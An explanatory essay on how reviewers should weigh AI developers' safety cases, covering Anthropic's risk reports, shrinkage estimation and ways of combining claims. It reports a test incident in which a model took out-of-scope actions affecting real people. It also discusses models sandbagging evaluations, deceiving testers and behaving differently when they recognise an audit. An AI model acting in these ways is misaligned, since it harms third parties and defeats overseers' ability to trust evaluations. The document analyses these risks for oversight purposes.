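Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the decomposition an accounting identity that is true by definition but of doubtful use when nobody can measure the factors. It still helps a reviewer see which judgement is missing or vague, but it can also make the judgements look more independent than they are.

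Nearly all of these arguments depend on Anthropic's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment across many situations has a 1% probability and that safeguards would fail to prevent the harm 30% of the time. The chance of unprevented harm is then 0.3%. If the models do have strong covert capabilities, both figures rise, say to 10% and 90%, which gives 9%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the models have these capabilities should put the overall figure at about 1.2%. That is about four times the original estimate, and about three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong.

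Anthropic thought its claims about the covered pathways supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that two of the report's four risk ratings rose and that neither went above "low". Raising a rating because the reasoning may be faulty is good practice, although without numbers nobody can tell whether one step was enough. Mowshowitz, who also favoured "low", points out that Anthropic could hardly have chosen a lower rating, because it had rated engineered misalignment alone as "low" and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

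Mowshowitz accepts that strong covert capabilities are probably absent for now, but has several objections to the rest of the argument. One is to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown misalignment across many situations. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it, so there is less reason to expect its safeguards to work. Another is that ruling out the eight pathways, which Anthropic chose and prepared for, is weak evidence about dangers it didn't think of. The pathways aren't like a held-out test set, which is data that machine learning developers keep aside to check a model on cases it hasn't trained on.

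The scope of the argument also changed. The February report included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes settings, but according to Mowshowitz, the August threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic had already dropped leaks as a separate pathway between October and February. There may be good reasons for both changes, but a rating of "low" for a narrower set of harms is less reassuring than the same rating for the old set.

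The August risk report did not take full account of one recent incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic released the risk report about ten days after AISI published its account on 4 August, but had not yet examined the transcripts. Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October.

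Because the safeguards were off, the result provides little evidence about control. It is evidence against relying on the model's good behaviour alone, because the rate was 9 in 43, or about 21%. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 has a hidden long-term goal, but a model can do real damage without one by pursuing an assigned task too far.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's agreement here should count for somewhat less than its agreement with the Opus 4.6 report, because a review based on the report alone can find faults in the reasoning but can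 do little to check the facts. In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

Evaluation awareness has remained a problem since then. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The pilot's figure of about 5% for Opus 4 isn't directly comparable, because it counted conversations with clear written signs of awareness. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reviewer can't tell how far to discount the good behaviour in the audit.

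### A checklist for these claims

- Which claim would bring down the most others if it were false? Check that one first, and don't count the claims that depend on it as separate support.
- How many harmful actions would the model need to take? If one is enough, use the detection rate for a single attempt.
- How closely do the planted cases resemble the behaviour the monitor has to catch? Ask for the false-alarm rate as well, and who or what reads the alarms.
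- What happens after an alarm, how quickly, and could staff still undo the harm?
- How likely is it that a model with hidden dangerous goals would have passed the same assessment? If nobody can give even a rough range, a pass should count for little.
- How does the model behave when it recognises a test, compared with when it doesn't?
- What has the developer's monitoring missed before, for how long, and who found it?
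- Has the developer narrowed the harms or dropped a pathway since its last report?
- What observation would make the developer withdraw the claim, and who is looking for it?

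## Shrinking a weak estimate towards a prior

A reviewer who has found weak points in an argument still has to decide how far to move the developer's number. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the reviewer finds the reasoning sensible but shaky. Shrinkage, a statistical method, lets the reviewer give the argument some weight without fully accepting its figure. It moves the estimate towards a prior, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is.

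### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried to predict the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. A batting average is the share of at-bats that produce a hit. The obvious prediction is that each player will keep the average he started with. Those starting averages ranged from .156 (Alvis) to .400 (Clemente), and the group's average was about .265.

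Efron and Morris instead moved every player's starting average about 79% of the way towards the group average. Frank Robinson started at .378, so they predicted .286, and he went on to hit .298. Munson started at .178, so they predicted .244, and he hit .316. The shrunken predictions were closer than the starting averages for 15 of the 18 players, and their total squared error was 3.5 times smaller.

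The 79% came from the data. Luck has a large effect over 45 at-bats. Efron and Morris could calculate that if all 18 players were equally good, luck alone would make their squared differences from the group average add up to about 17 on the scale they used. The actual total was about 19, so most of the early differences were probably due to luck.

Their rule is a version of the James-Stein estimator:

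new estimate = target + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (observation − target)

Here k is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared distances between the observations and the target, divided by the noise variance. If the target is the group's average, k − 2 becomes k − 3, so the rule moves each baseball player's estimate 15/19, or 79%, of the way to the average. If S had been 100, the rule would have moved each estimate only 15% of the way.

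Stein proved in 1955 that such rules are possible. According to *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012), shrinking can give a lower expected total error than the separate averages whenever there are at least three quantities, whatever their true values and whichever fixed target is used. A poor target reduces the benefit but doesn't make the expected total error higher than theirs.

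That guarantee covers only the total error. Shrinkage lowered Clemente's predicted average from .400 to .290, but he hit .346, so the raw figure was slightly closer. Efron and Morris calculated that in a group of 18, the expected squared error for one player could be up to 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage. A safety reviewer usually has one model to judge and can't offset a bad estimate of it with good estimates of 17 others.

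Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far the rule could move any player's estimate. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's prediction was .351. The limit reduced the worst case from 4.6 times to about 1.5 times and kept 80% of the expected savings.

### The formula for a single estimate

A reviewer with only one estimate doesn't have 17 others from which to learn how much to shrink it, so that amount has to come from the prior. The prior for the true value θ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with centre m and variance t². The developer's estimate x has a normally distributed error with variance s².

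Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves together. The most probable value of θ is then the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

(θ − m)²/t² + (x − θ)²/s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − m)/t² = (x − θ)/s², and solving for θ gives:

θ = w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = t²/(t² + s²)

So the estimate gets weight w and the prior gets weight 1 − w. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so this weighted average is also the centre of the new curve. Its variance is t²s²/(t² + s²), which is smaller than either t² or s². Efron and Morris derive the James-Stein rule from the same model, except that they estimate t² from the spread of the players' batting averages.

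The weight a reviewer should give an estimate depends on how its error compares with the prior's spread. An imprecise estimate can still deserve a lot of weight if the reviewer knew even less beforehand.

### A developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000

Estimates of small risks tend to be wrong by factors of ten rather than by fixed amounts, so a base-10 logarithmic scale suits them. On this scale, a risk of 1 in 100 is −2, and the developer's 1 in 100,000 is −5. Suppose the reviewer's prior is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1. Before reading the case, the reviewer then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. These numbers are only illustrative.

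If the estimate rests on argument, its error might have a standard deviation of 2, which is a factor of 100 in either direction. The estimate's weight is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new centre is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−2) = −2.6, or about 1 in 400. If good tests support the estimate, the standard deviation might be 0.5, a factor of about three. The weight is then 0.8, and the new centre is −4.4, or about 1 in 25,000.

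These centres are medians, meaning that the true risk is as likely to be above them as below. A board deciding on release should care more about the expected risk, which is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is. On this scale it works out as:

expected risk = 10^(centre + 1.15 × variance)

The variance after shrinking is 0.8 for the argued estimate, so its expected risk is 10^(−1.68), or about 2%. That is eight times the median. For the tested estimate, the variance is 0.2 and the expected risk is about 0.007%. (The bell curve gives a little probability to risks above 100%, which are impossible. Counting those as 100% lowers the first figure from 2.1% to 1.9% and doesn't noticeably change the second.)

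| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Centre | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.007% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,200 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 in 400 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 4% |

The expected risk is much higher than the centre because the upper tail dominates the average. In the argued case, the true risk has only about a 4% chance of exceeding 1 in 10, but that possibility contributes more than half of the expected risk. A reviewer who reported only "about 1 in 400" would leave out most of what the board should worry about.

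Even a shaky argument for a risk of 1 in 100,000 cut the reviewer's expected risk by a factor of four, from about 8% under the prior to about 2%. But that is still about 2,000 times the developer's figure.

Even without the prior, the expected risk would be much higher than the developer's figure. If a reviewer treated every order of magnitude as equally likely beforehand, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 with an error of 2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) would still imply an expected risk of roughly 1%.

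### Karnofsky's case against taking estimates literally

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) made a similar argument about charity. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. He was criticising donors who multiplied several rough guesses together, got a very high figure for the good a donation would do, and acted on it. He argued that they should not take such an estimate literally, even if it was as likely to be too low as too high, because they also knew something about how much good donations usually do.

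He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate got this result by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the average of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. Under that formula, three perfect reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

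Karnofsky also objected to ad hoc discounts, which are common in safety work too. A developer might multiply its risk estimate by ten "to be conservative". In the example above, this gives 1 in 10,000, which is still nearly 200 times lower than the expected risk of 2%. The right discount depends on the error of the estimate, the spread of the prior and the distance between the estimate and the prior, but a fixed factor doesn't vary with any of these.

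A more extreme claim can deserve less belief than a moderate one. Karnofsky showed that if an estimate's error grows in proportion to the claim, a large enough claim hardly moves the final answer. The same can happen on the log scale. Suppose the developer claimed 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000, and the error grew from 2 to about 4.7, in proportion to the claim's distance from the prior. The centre would then be about 1 in 200, which is less reassuring than the 1 in 400 from the more modest claim. If the error stayed at 2, the centre would be about 1 in 2,500. So a reviewer should ask what extra evidence supports the more extreme claim.

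Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. But Karnofsky doubted that people could usually apply the formula to real decisions, because they can't put reasonable numbers on the prior or the error. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others criticise it, though he acknowledged that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want. That danger is greater in a safety case, because its author usually wants to release the model. So a rough calculation that outsiders can check seems better than an intuition they can't, provided nobody treats the result as a measurement.

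The philosopher Toby Ord, replying in the comments, agreed that estimates need adjusting but thought that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for some cases, including extreme ones. This matters for AI because, if most models are practically harmless and a few are very dangerous, a single bell curve peaks in between, where there may be hardly any models. A reviewer who expects this split should treat "harmless" and "dangerous" as separate hypotheses and compare them with a likelihood ratio.

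### When the developer picks the best of several arguments

Shrinkage is more important when somebody has chosen an estimate because it looked good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

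Smith and Winkler give an example with three options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates each have a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that it shrinks more slowly than their original simulation, which contained an error, had shown. When the true values were one standard error apart, the average disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22.

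The problem is worst when a developer has three arguments about the same risk, because all three are estimates of one true value. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 2,000, and each argument has an independent typical error of 2 orders of magnitude. The lowest of the three estimates will on average be too low by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. So the developer can expect to have an argument for 1 in 100,000 even if nobody has been dishonest or made a systematic mistake. If the typical error were 0.5 orders of magnitude, the lowest estimate would typically be too low by a factor of only about 2.7.

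The developer may still be right to lead with its strongest argument. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the estimate attached to a decision too optimistic but doesn't make the decision itself bad.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". This adjustment works if the reviewer can see every estimate. If the developer shows only the most favourable argument, the ordinary formula shrinks the estimate too little, because it treats the lowest of three draws as a typical draw. A reviewer who knows that the other two exist, but not what they concluded, can add back the 1.7 orders of magnitude before applying the formula. This moves the centre from 1 in 400 to roughly 1 in 250. A better approach is to ask the developer for every estimate it made, including the ones it dropped,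 and combine them.

The same applies to tests. A developer that scores an evaluation in several ways and reports the most reassuring score has picked the best of several noisy results. A developer that trains several versions of a model and releases the one that scored as safest has also done this, though the curse is weaker if the versions really differ in safety.

### Choosing a prior without a past record

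A prior usually comes from a reference class, the set of comparable past cases. Karnofsky's example was a charity that treats intestinal worms, which a donor could compare with other such charities, with health charities or with charities in general. Choosing a class for a new AI model is similarly hard. Its risk seems low if the class is earlier models from the same developer, since none has caused a catastrophe, and higher if the class is new software with privileged access to important systems. Another possible class is models that could do most of their developer's research, but nobody has a record of those.

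There are reasons to be wary of using earlier models, even though they are the most tempting class. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible to support a reliability claim about machine learning software with data from earlier versions, because people can't explain how the models work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that do carry over a safety record from before a change, but they assume the change was an improvement. For an AI model that has become more capable, whether the change made it safer is usually the point in dispute.

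The choice of prior matters much less for a well-tested estimate. Suppose one reviewer's prior is centred at 1 in 100 and another's at 1 in 10,000. For the tested estimate of 1 in 100,000, they end at 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 63,000, which is close enough for most purposes. For the argued estimate, they end at 1 in 400 and 1 in 16,000. So the reviewer should first check whether the disagreement about the prior would change the decision. If it would, the developer can argue for a better reference class or improve the evidence, which could resolve much of the disagreement.

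Using two reference classes also doesn't just average their results. A reviewer who gives these two priors equal weight and then updates on the argued estimate gets an expected risk of about 0.6%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the pessimistic class, even though the estimate has made that class less probable.

Reviewers who don't want to commit to a full prior can use an engineering method called conservative Bayesian inference. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the reviewer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this can support assessments of software such as nuclear power plant protection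 systems.

For example, a reviewer might say only that there is a 90% chance that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100. The most pessimistic prior that fits this puts 90% on a risk of exactly 1 in 100 and 10% on certain disaster, so the expected risk is about 11%. Once the system has run for a while without a disaster, disaster can't have been certain, so a different prior becomes the worst case. The worst case also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism.

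The method makes the reviewer's assumptions clear, but somebody still has to justify the 90%. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, objects to the whole approach for this reason. It argues that Bayesian adjustment may work well for organisations with plenty of data on past estimates and outcomes, but that new problems lack such data, and "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." It recommends analysing a problem with several different models and trusting conclusions that hold under most of them.

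This is a good reason not to rely on a single prior or report the result to two decimal places. But a reviewer who won't state a prior still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and will probably use an unstated one. Running the calculation with several priors is also a way of using several models. It helps if the reviewer writes the priors down before reading the developer's estimate, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that gives the desired answer.

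### Setting the error of an argument

Reviewers can often calculate the random error in a test result from the number of trials. An argument has no trials, but reviewers can start to gauge the error in its estimate by breaking the estimate into the guesses behind it. Suppose a developer multiplied four independent guesses, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. On a base-10 log scale, the variances add up to 4, so the standard deviation of the total is 2, or a factor of 100. If the guesses share an assumption and tend to be wrong in the same direction, the error is larger.

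Another way is to ask several people to make the estimate separately and see how much they disagree. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes using language models as the panel of experts to estimate the probability of each basic claim. This is easier to reproduce, but because the models have similar training, the spread between their answers is probably too small to use as the error. A panel of people from one field has the same problem to a lesser extent.

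The best way to estimate the error would be from a track record. A developer could use the same kind of reasoning to predict things that people can soon check, such as how often its next model will succeed at a difficult task, and publish how far off it was. If its predictions of small probabilities are typically off by a factor of 30, the error is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The error should be larger for predictions of catastrophe, because nobody can check them this way.

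The reviewer only needs a rough estimate of how wrong an argument could be. In the table above, raising the error from 1 to 2 multiplies the expected risk by about 16, but raising it from 2 to 3 only doubles it. Once it is clear that an argument could be wrong by a factor of 100, it makes little difference how much larger the error could be.

### Shrinking in the wrong direction

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards the prior, which can raise or lower the estimated risk, so it is not always cautious in a safety review. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which shrinking a single estimate helps, by comparing the reduction in noise with the bias from a poorly chosen prior. With a weight of 0.2 and an error of 2, shrinking towards 1 in 100 reduces the average squared error only if the true risk is higher than about 1 in 28,000. If the model is as safe as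 the developer claims, the reviewer would have done better to accept the developer's figure.

Rejecting a safe model deprives people of whatever good it would have done and teaches developers that careful reasoning won't earn them credit. Karnofsky similarly warned that making a prior too strong means ignoring new evidence.

Shrinking towards "safe" can do more damage. Suppose a reviewer takes earlier models as the reference class and starts at a risk of 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1. A rough argument, with an error of 2, then puts the new model's risk at 1 in 10. The formula gives a centre of about 1 in 16,000 and an expected risk of about 0.05%, so the reviewer might dismiss the warning. But if the new model is a large step up in ability, the earlier models are weaker evidence about it. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 raises the expected risk to about 4%. As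 with Clemente, the formula shrinks the estimate for an exceptional case too far unless the prior allows for such cases.

Statistical pooling can have a similar effect on test results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when a language model evaluation has enough data, tested for an effect in nine sets of results. Analysed separately, six showed no meaningful effect and three were undecided. Pooling shrank the noisier results more towards the group, and all nine then counted as showing no meaningful effect. Pooling is reasonable if the nine sets are alike, but if one had measured a rare dangerous behaviour, the reviewer would want to see its separate result as well.

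The reviewer should use the same formula for warnings as for reassurances, and account for the greater harm of a catastrophe when setting the acceptable level of risk for release. Making the prior more pessimistic for that reason would count the harm twice.

### Shrinkage does not correct bias

The formula assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If every test underestimates the risk for the same reason, shrinkage removes only part of the mistake, and it removes less when the test looks more precise.

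Suppose a model's true risk is 1 in 1,000, but it deliberately underperforms, so the tests give an estimate of 1 in 100,000. With an error of 0.5, the formula gives 1 in 25,000, which is 25 times too low. If the developer then runs many more trials and reduces the error to 0.1, the weight on the test estimate rises to 0.99, and the result moves further from the truth, to about 1 in 93,000.

A reviewer can allow for this by including possible bias in the error. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the noise and 1.5 for the unknown bias, so the combined variance is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The weight on the tested estimate then falls from 0.8 to 0.29, the centre becomes about 1 in 720, and the expected risk rises from 0.007% to about 0.9%. More trials would hardly change these results because they reduce only the variance from noise, whereas evidence that the model wasn't holding back would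 reduce the larger variance from bias.

If the reviewer has reason to think the bias runs in one direction, they should move the estimate as well as widen its error before shrinking it. A developer's interest in releasing the model is one such reason. The size of the correction is a matter of judgement, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

### Whether anyone has used the method

No published safety case for a frontier AI model appears to have used shrinkage formally. Using it to review such cases is a proposal, and reviewers should say so when they present the results. The formula needs an estimate and its error. DeepMind's case and Anthropic's risk reports include no number for the overall risk, so a reviewer would have to invent both.

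Even safety cases that include a number usually omit its error. In their trial, Barrett and colleagues drafted a case for a fictional robotics company, claiming that the company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allowed 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and the same for all other harm. They noted, among other doubts about the draft, that nobody had derived the target or assessed confidence in it.

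Related fields commonly use these statistical methods. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same weight formula to the people who rate AI outputs for training, so that estimates for raters with little data move further towards the average. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes using prior confidence in a low failure rate to reduce the miles of testing needed, in some cases to a feasible number. Car developers can count miles and failures, which makes both the prior and the error easier to defend.

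AI developers could make the method usable without agreeing on a prior. They would need to publish a central estimate of the risk, say how many factors of ten it could be off by, and list the other estimates they considered. Each reader could then use their own prior.

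## Combining claims and allowing for faulty reasoning

After weighing each part of a safety case and discounting the weak ones, a reviewer has to combine them into one judgement about the top claim. The arithmetic is easy, but the right formula depends on how the claims relate to each other, which is often unclear from the diagram.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take three claims that support a fourth. A reviewer has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in the three. Confidence in the fourth could then be almost anything from 55% upwards:

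| How the three claims support the fourth | Confidence in the fourth |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, and nobody knows how their failures relate | At least 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| All three must be true, and the later ones are more likely if the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a different situation, and the situations are equally likely | 85% |
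| Each supports the whole claim by itself, but they may share all their weaknesses | At least 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim by itself, and their weaknesses are independent | 99.7% |

### Claims that must all be true

Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of them necessary, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each step.

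The steps may not be independent. With ten steps at 95% confidence each, if no two could fail together, their doubts would add up, leaving 50% confidence in the whole argument. If all ten could only fail together, confidence would be 95%. Adding the doubts, which engineers call the "sum of doubts", gives a safe minimum because it requires no assumption about how the failures relate. The choice of formula matters less when every step is strong. At 99.5% per step, adding the doubts gives 95.0% confidence and multiplying the confidences gives 95.1%.

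A reviewer can often avoid assuming independence by estimating how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true. In the third row of the table, the reviewer has 90% confidence in the first claim, 89% in the second if the first is true, and 95% in the third if both are true. Multiplying these gives 76% confidence that all three are true, regardless of why the claims are related.

A chain of reasoning is no more likely to hold than its weakest step. If nine steps are each 99% likely to hold and one is 70% likely, the product is 64%, and making the nine strong steps certain would raise it only to 70%. The reviewer should therefore spend any remaining time on the weak step.

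Multiplying the steps' probabilities also makes careful developers look worse. If a developer writes down an assumption that the argument already relied on, and gives it 95% like the other ten steps, the total falls from 60% to 57%, although the system is just as safe. Reviewers who compare two cases by their totals should first add the missing assumptions to the shorter one.

Averaging, as in the fourth row of the table, is right only when the claims cover alternative situations. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for cases that divide an argument by hazard. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. They then multiply this by 99% confidence that the parts cover everything and don't overlap, which gives 89.6%.

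But a deployed AI model faces most of its hazards at once. Suppose a case covers 20 ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, and the reviewer is 99% confident that the developer has blocked each of 19 but only 60% confident about the other. The reviewer's average confidence is 97%. If the model could use any of the 20, though, all the claims have to be true, and multiplying the confidence levels gives 50%. A reviewer who sees an average in a safety case should check that the situations are alternatives.

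### Several arguments for the same claim

Developers often support a claim with two separate arguments, so that the claim can survive if either one fails. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood connect this practice with the saying "two heads are better than one".

If two arguments each leave 10% doubt and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%. This gives 99% confidence. But suppose half of each argument's doubt has a shared cause, for example because both rely on the same method of bringing out the model's abilities. There is then a 5% chance that the shared cause defeats both arguments. In the other 95% of cases, each has to fail for its own reasons, with probability 5.3%, so that its total doubt is still 10%. The chance that both fail is:

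0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053

Confidence in the claim is therefore 94.7%. A third argument with the same shared weakness would add almost nothing:

| Share of each argument's doubt that has a common cause | Two arguments at 90% | Three arguments at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

In Anthropic's pilot report on Opus 4, the alignment tests and the monitoring both depended on the model being unable to hide what it was doing. A reviewer should judge a shared claim like this once, separately from the two arguments that rely on it.

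A reviewer's own prior can also be a shared cause. Suppose a reviewer was 80% confident in a claim before reading anything, and either of two independent arguments alone would raise this to 90%. Each argument then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25. Together they raise the odds from 4:1 to about 20:1, which is about 95% confidence. The reviewer would reach 99% only by counting the initial 80% twice.

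Uncertainty about independence doesn't make the second argument harmful either. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% confidence from an analysis of the code, which gives 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply by their 90% confidence in that independence and get 89.5%, less than the tests gave alone. This is too low, because the tests still give 95% if the analysis is redundant. The average of 99.5% and 95%, weighted 90% to 10%, is about 99%.

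### How a second argument can reduce confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied two arguments, or "legs", supporting the claim that a simplified safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal verification that the system met its specification.

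The legs share a weakness, although they look very different. The tests rely on an oracle to judge the outputs, and an error in the specification makes an error in the oracle more likely. Littlewood and Wright represented these connections in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram showing which uncertain facts depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. They left 12 of the probabilities adjustable so that they could study many possible experts instead of one.

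Littlewood and Wright concentrated on the best outcome, in which the system passes every test and the verification succeeds. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to one third of what it had been, which would take a reviewer from 90% confidence to about 97%. They were sceptical of claiming 99% from two legs at 90%, partly because theoretical and experimental work on backup systems had found independence "extremely elusive".

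They also found that a completely successful second leg can sometimes leave the reviewer less confident than before. This sounds impossible, but a simple example shows one way it could happen. After the tests, suppose a reviewer thinks there are three possibilities:

- The system is safe (90%).
- The specification leaves out a dangerous situation, so the tests missed it too (6%).
- The system has some other flaw that the tests missed (4%).

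The verification then succeeds. Suppose the chance of success was 50% for a safe system, because a complete specification is hard to verify, 95% if the specification left out the difficult part, and zero with the other kind of flaw. Confidence that the system is safe is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.057), or about 89%. The success ruled out the other kind of flaw but made an incomplete specification, which is worse, more likely.

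The same could happen with an AI model that performs perfectly in a behavioural audit. If well-intentioned models usually make a few mistakes, a model that recognises the audit might be more likely than they are to produce a perfect record. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether such reversals happen when experts judge real systems. But a reviewer can check for one by asking how probable the second result would be under each explanation that the first result left open.

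### When the argument itself may be wrong

A model can be harmless even if the developer's argument for its safety is wrong, so a 60% chance that the argument is sound doesn't imply a 40% chance of catastrophe. To estimate the risk, the reviewer also has to ask how dangerous the model would be if the argument failed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. They point out that when an expert calculates such a probability, the result is the probability of the event *given that the argument is correct*. But the theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or the calculation might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

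The formula follows from dividing the possibilities in two. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the total risk is the sum of the risk in each case, weighted by how likely that case is:

risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million. The reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The total is:

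0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

This is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the developer's figure, even though the reviewer is 99% sure the argument is right. Almost all the risk comes from the second term. If the developer refined the argument and claimed 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000. If an independent check instead reduced the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1 in 91,000.

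The ten-step argument above had a 40% chance of containing a failed step. If the risk is 1% when a step fails, the total risk is at least 0.4%, or 1 in 250, however small a risk the argument claims to show.

The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate, but 1% is not pessimistic for a complicated argument about a new technology. Even careful published work can contain errors, as Smith and Winkler's simulation did. A reviewer could base a first estimate on how often outside reviews of similar safety cases have found an error serious enough to invalidate an argument.

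To estimate the risk if the argument is flawed, a reviewer can start with the risk they would have assigned without the argument. But some flaws would themselves suggest a higher risk. Suppose the 1% chance of a flaw consists of a 0.9% chance of an ordinary mistake and a 0.1% chance that the model deceived its testers. If the risk is 1% after an ordinary mistake and 20% after a deception, the total rises to about 1 in 3,400, and most of it comes from the possibility of deception.

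Shrinkage adjusts for a number that may be imprecise, while this formula allows for an argument that may be worthless. A reviewer can use both, but shouldn't apply them to the same doubt. If the error used for shrinkage already includes the possibility that the whole argument fails, the formula would count that possibility again.

### The most cautious version

Sometimes a reviewer has no idea how dangerous a system would be if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, provide a bound for this situation. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is below y. The strongest claim this supports is that the overall probability of failure is no more than:

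x + y − xy

This formula comes from the worst case that fits what the expert said. With probability 1 − x, the expert is right and the failure probability is y, the highest value the claim allows. With probability x, the expert is wrong and the system is certain to fail. The total failure probability is (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For example, 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 supports an overall failure probability no lower than about 1 in 91. To support 1 in 1,000 overall, the expert could make a stronger claim, such as 1 in 10,000, but would need 99.91% confidence in it.

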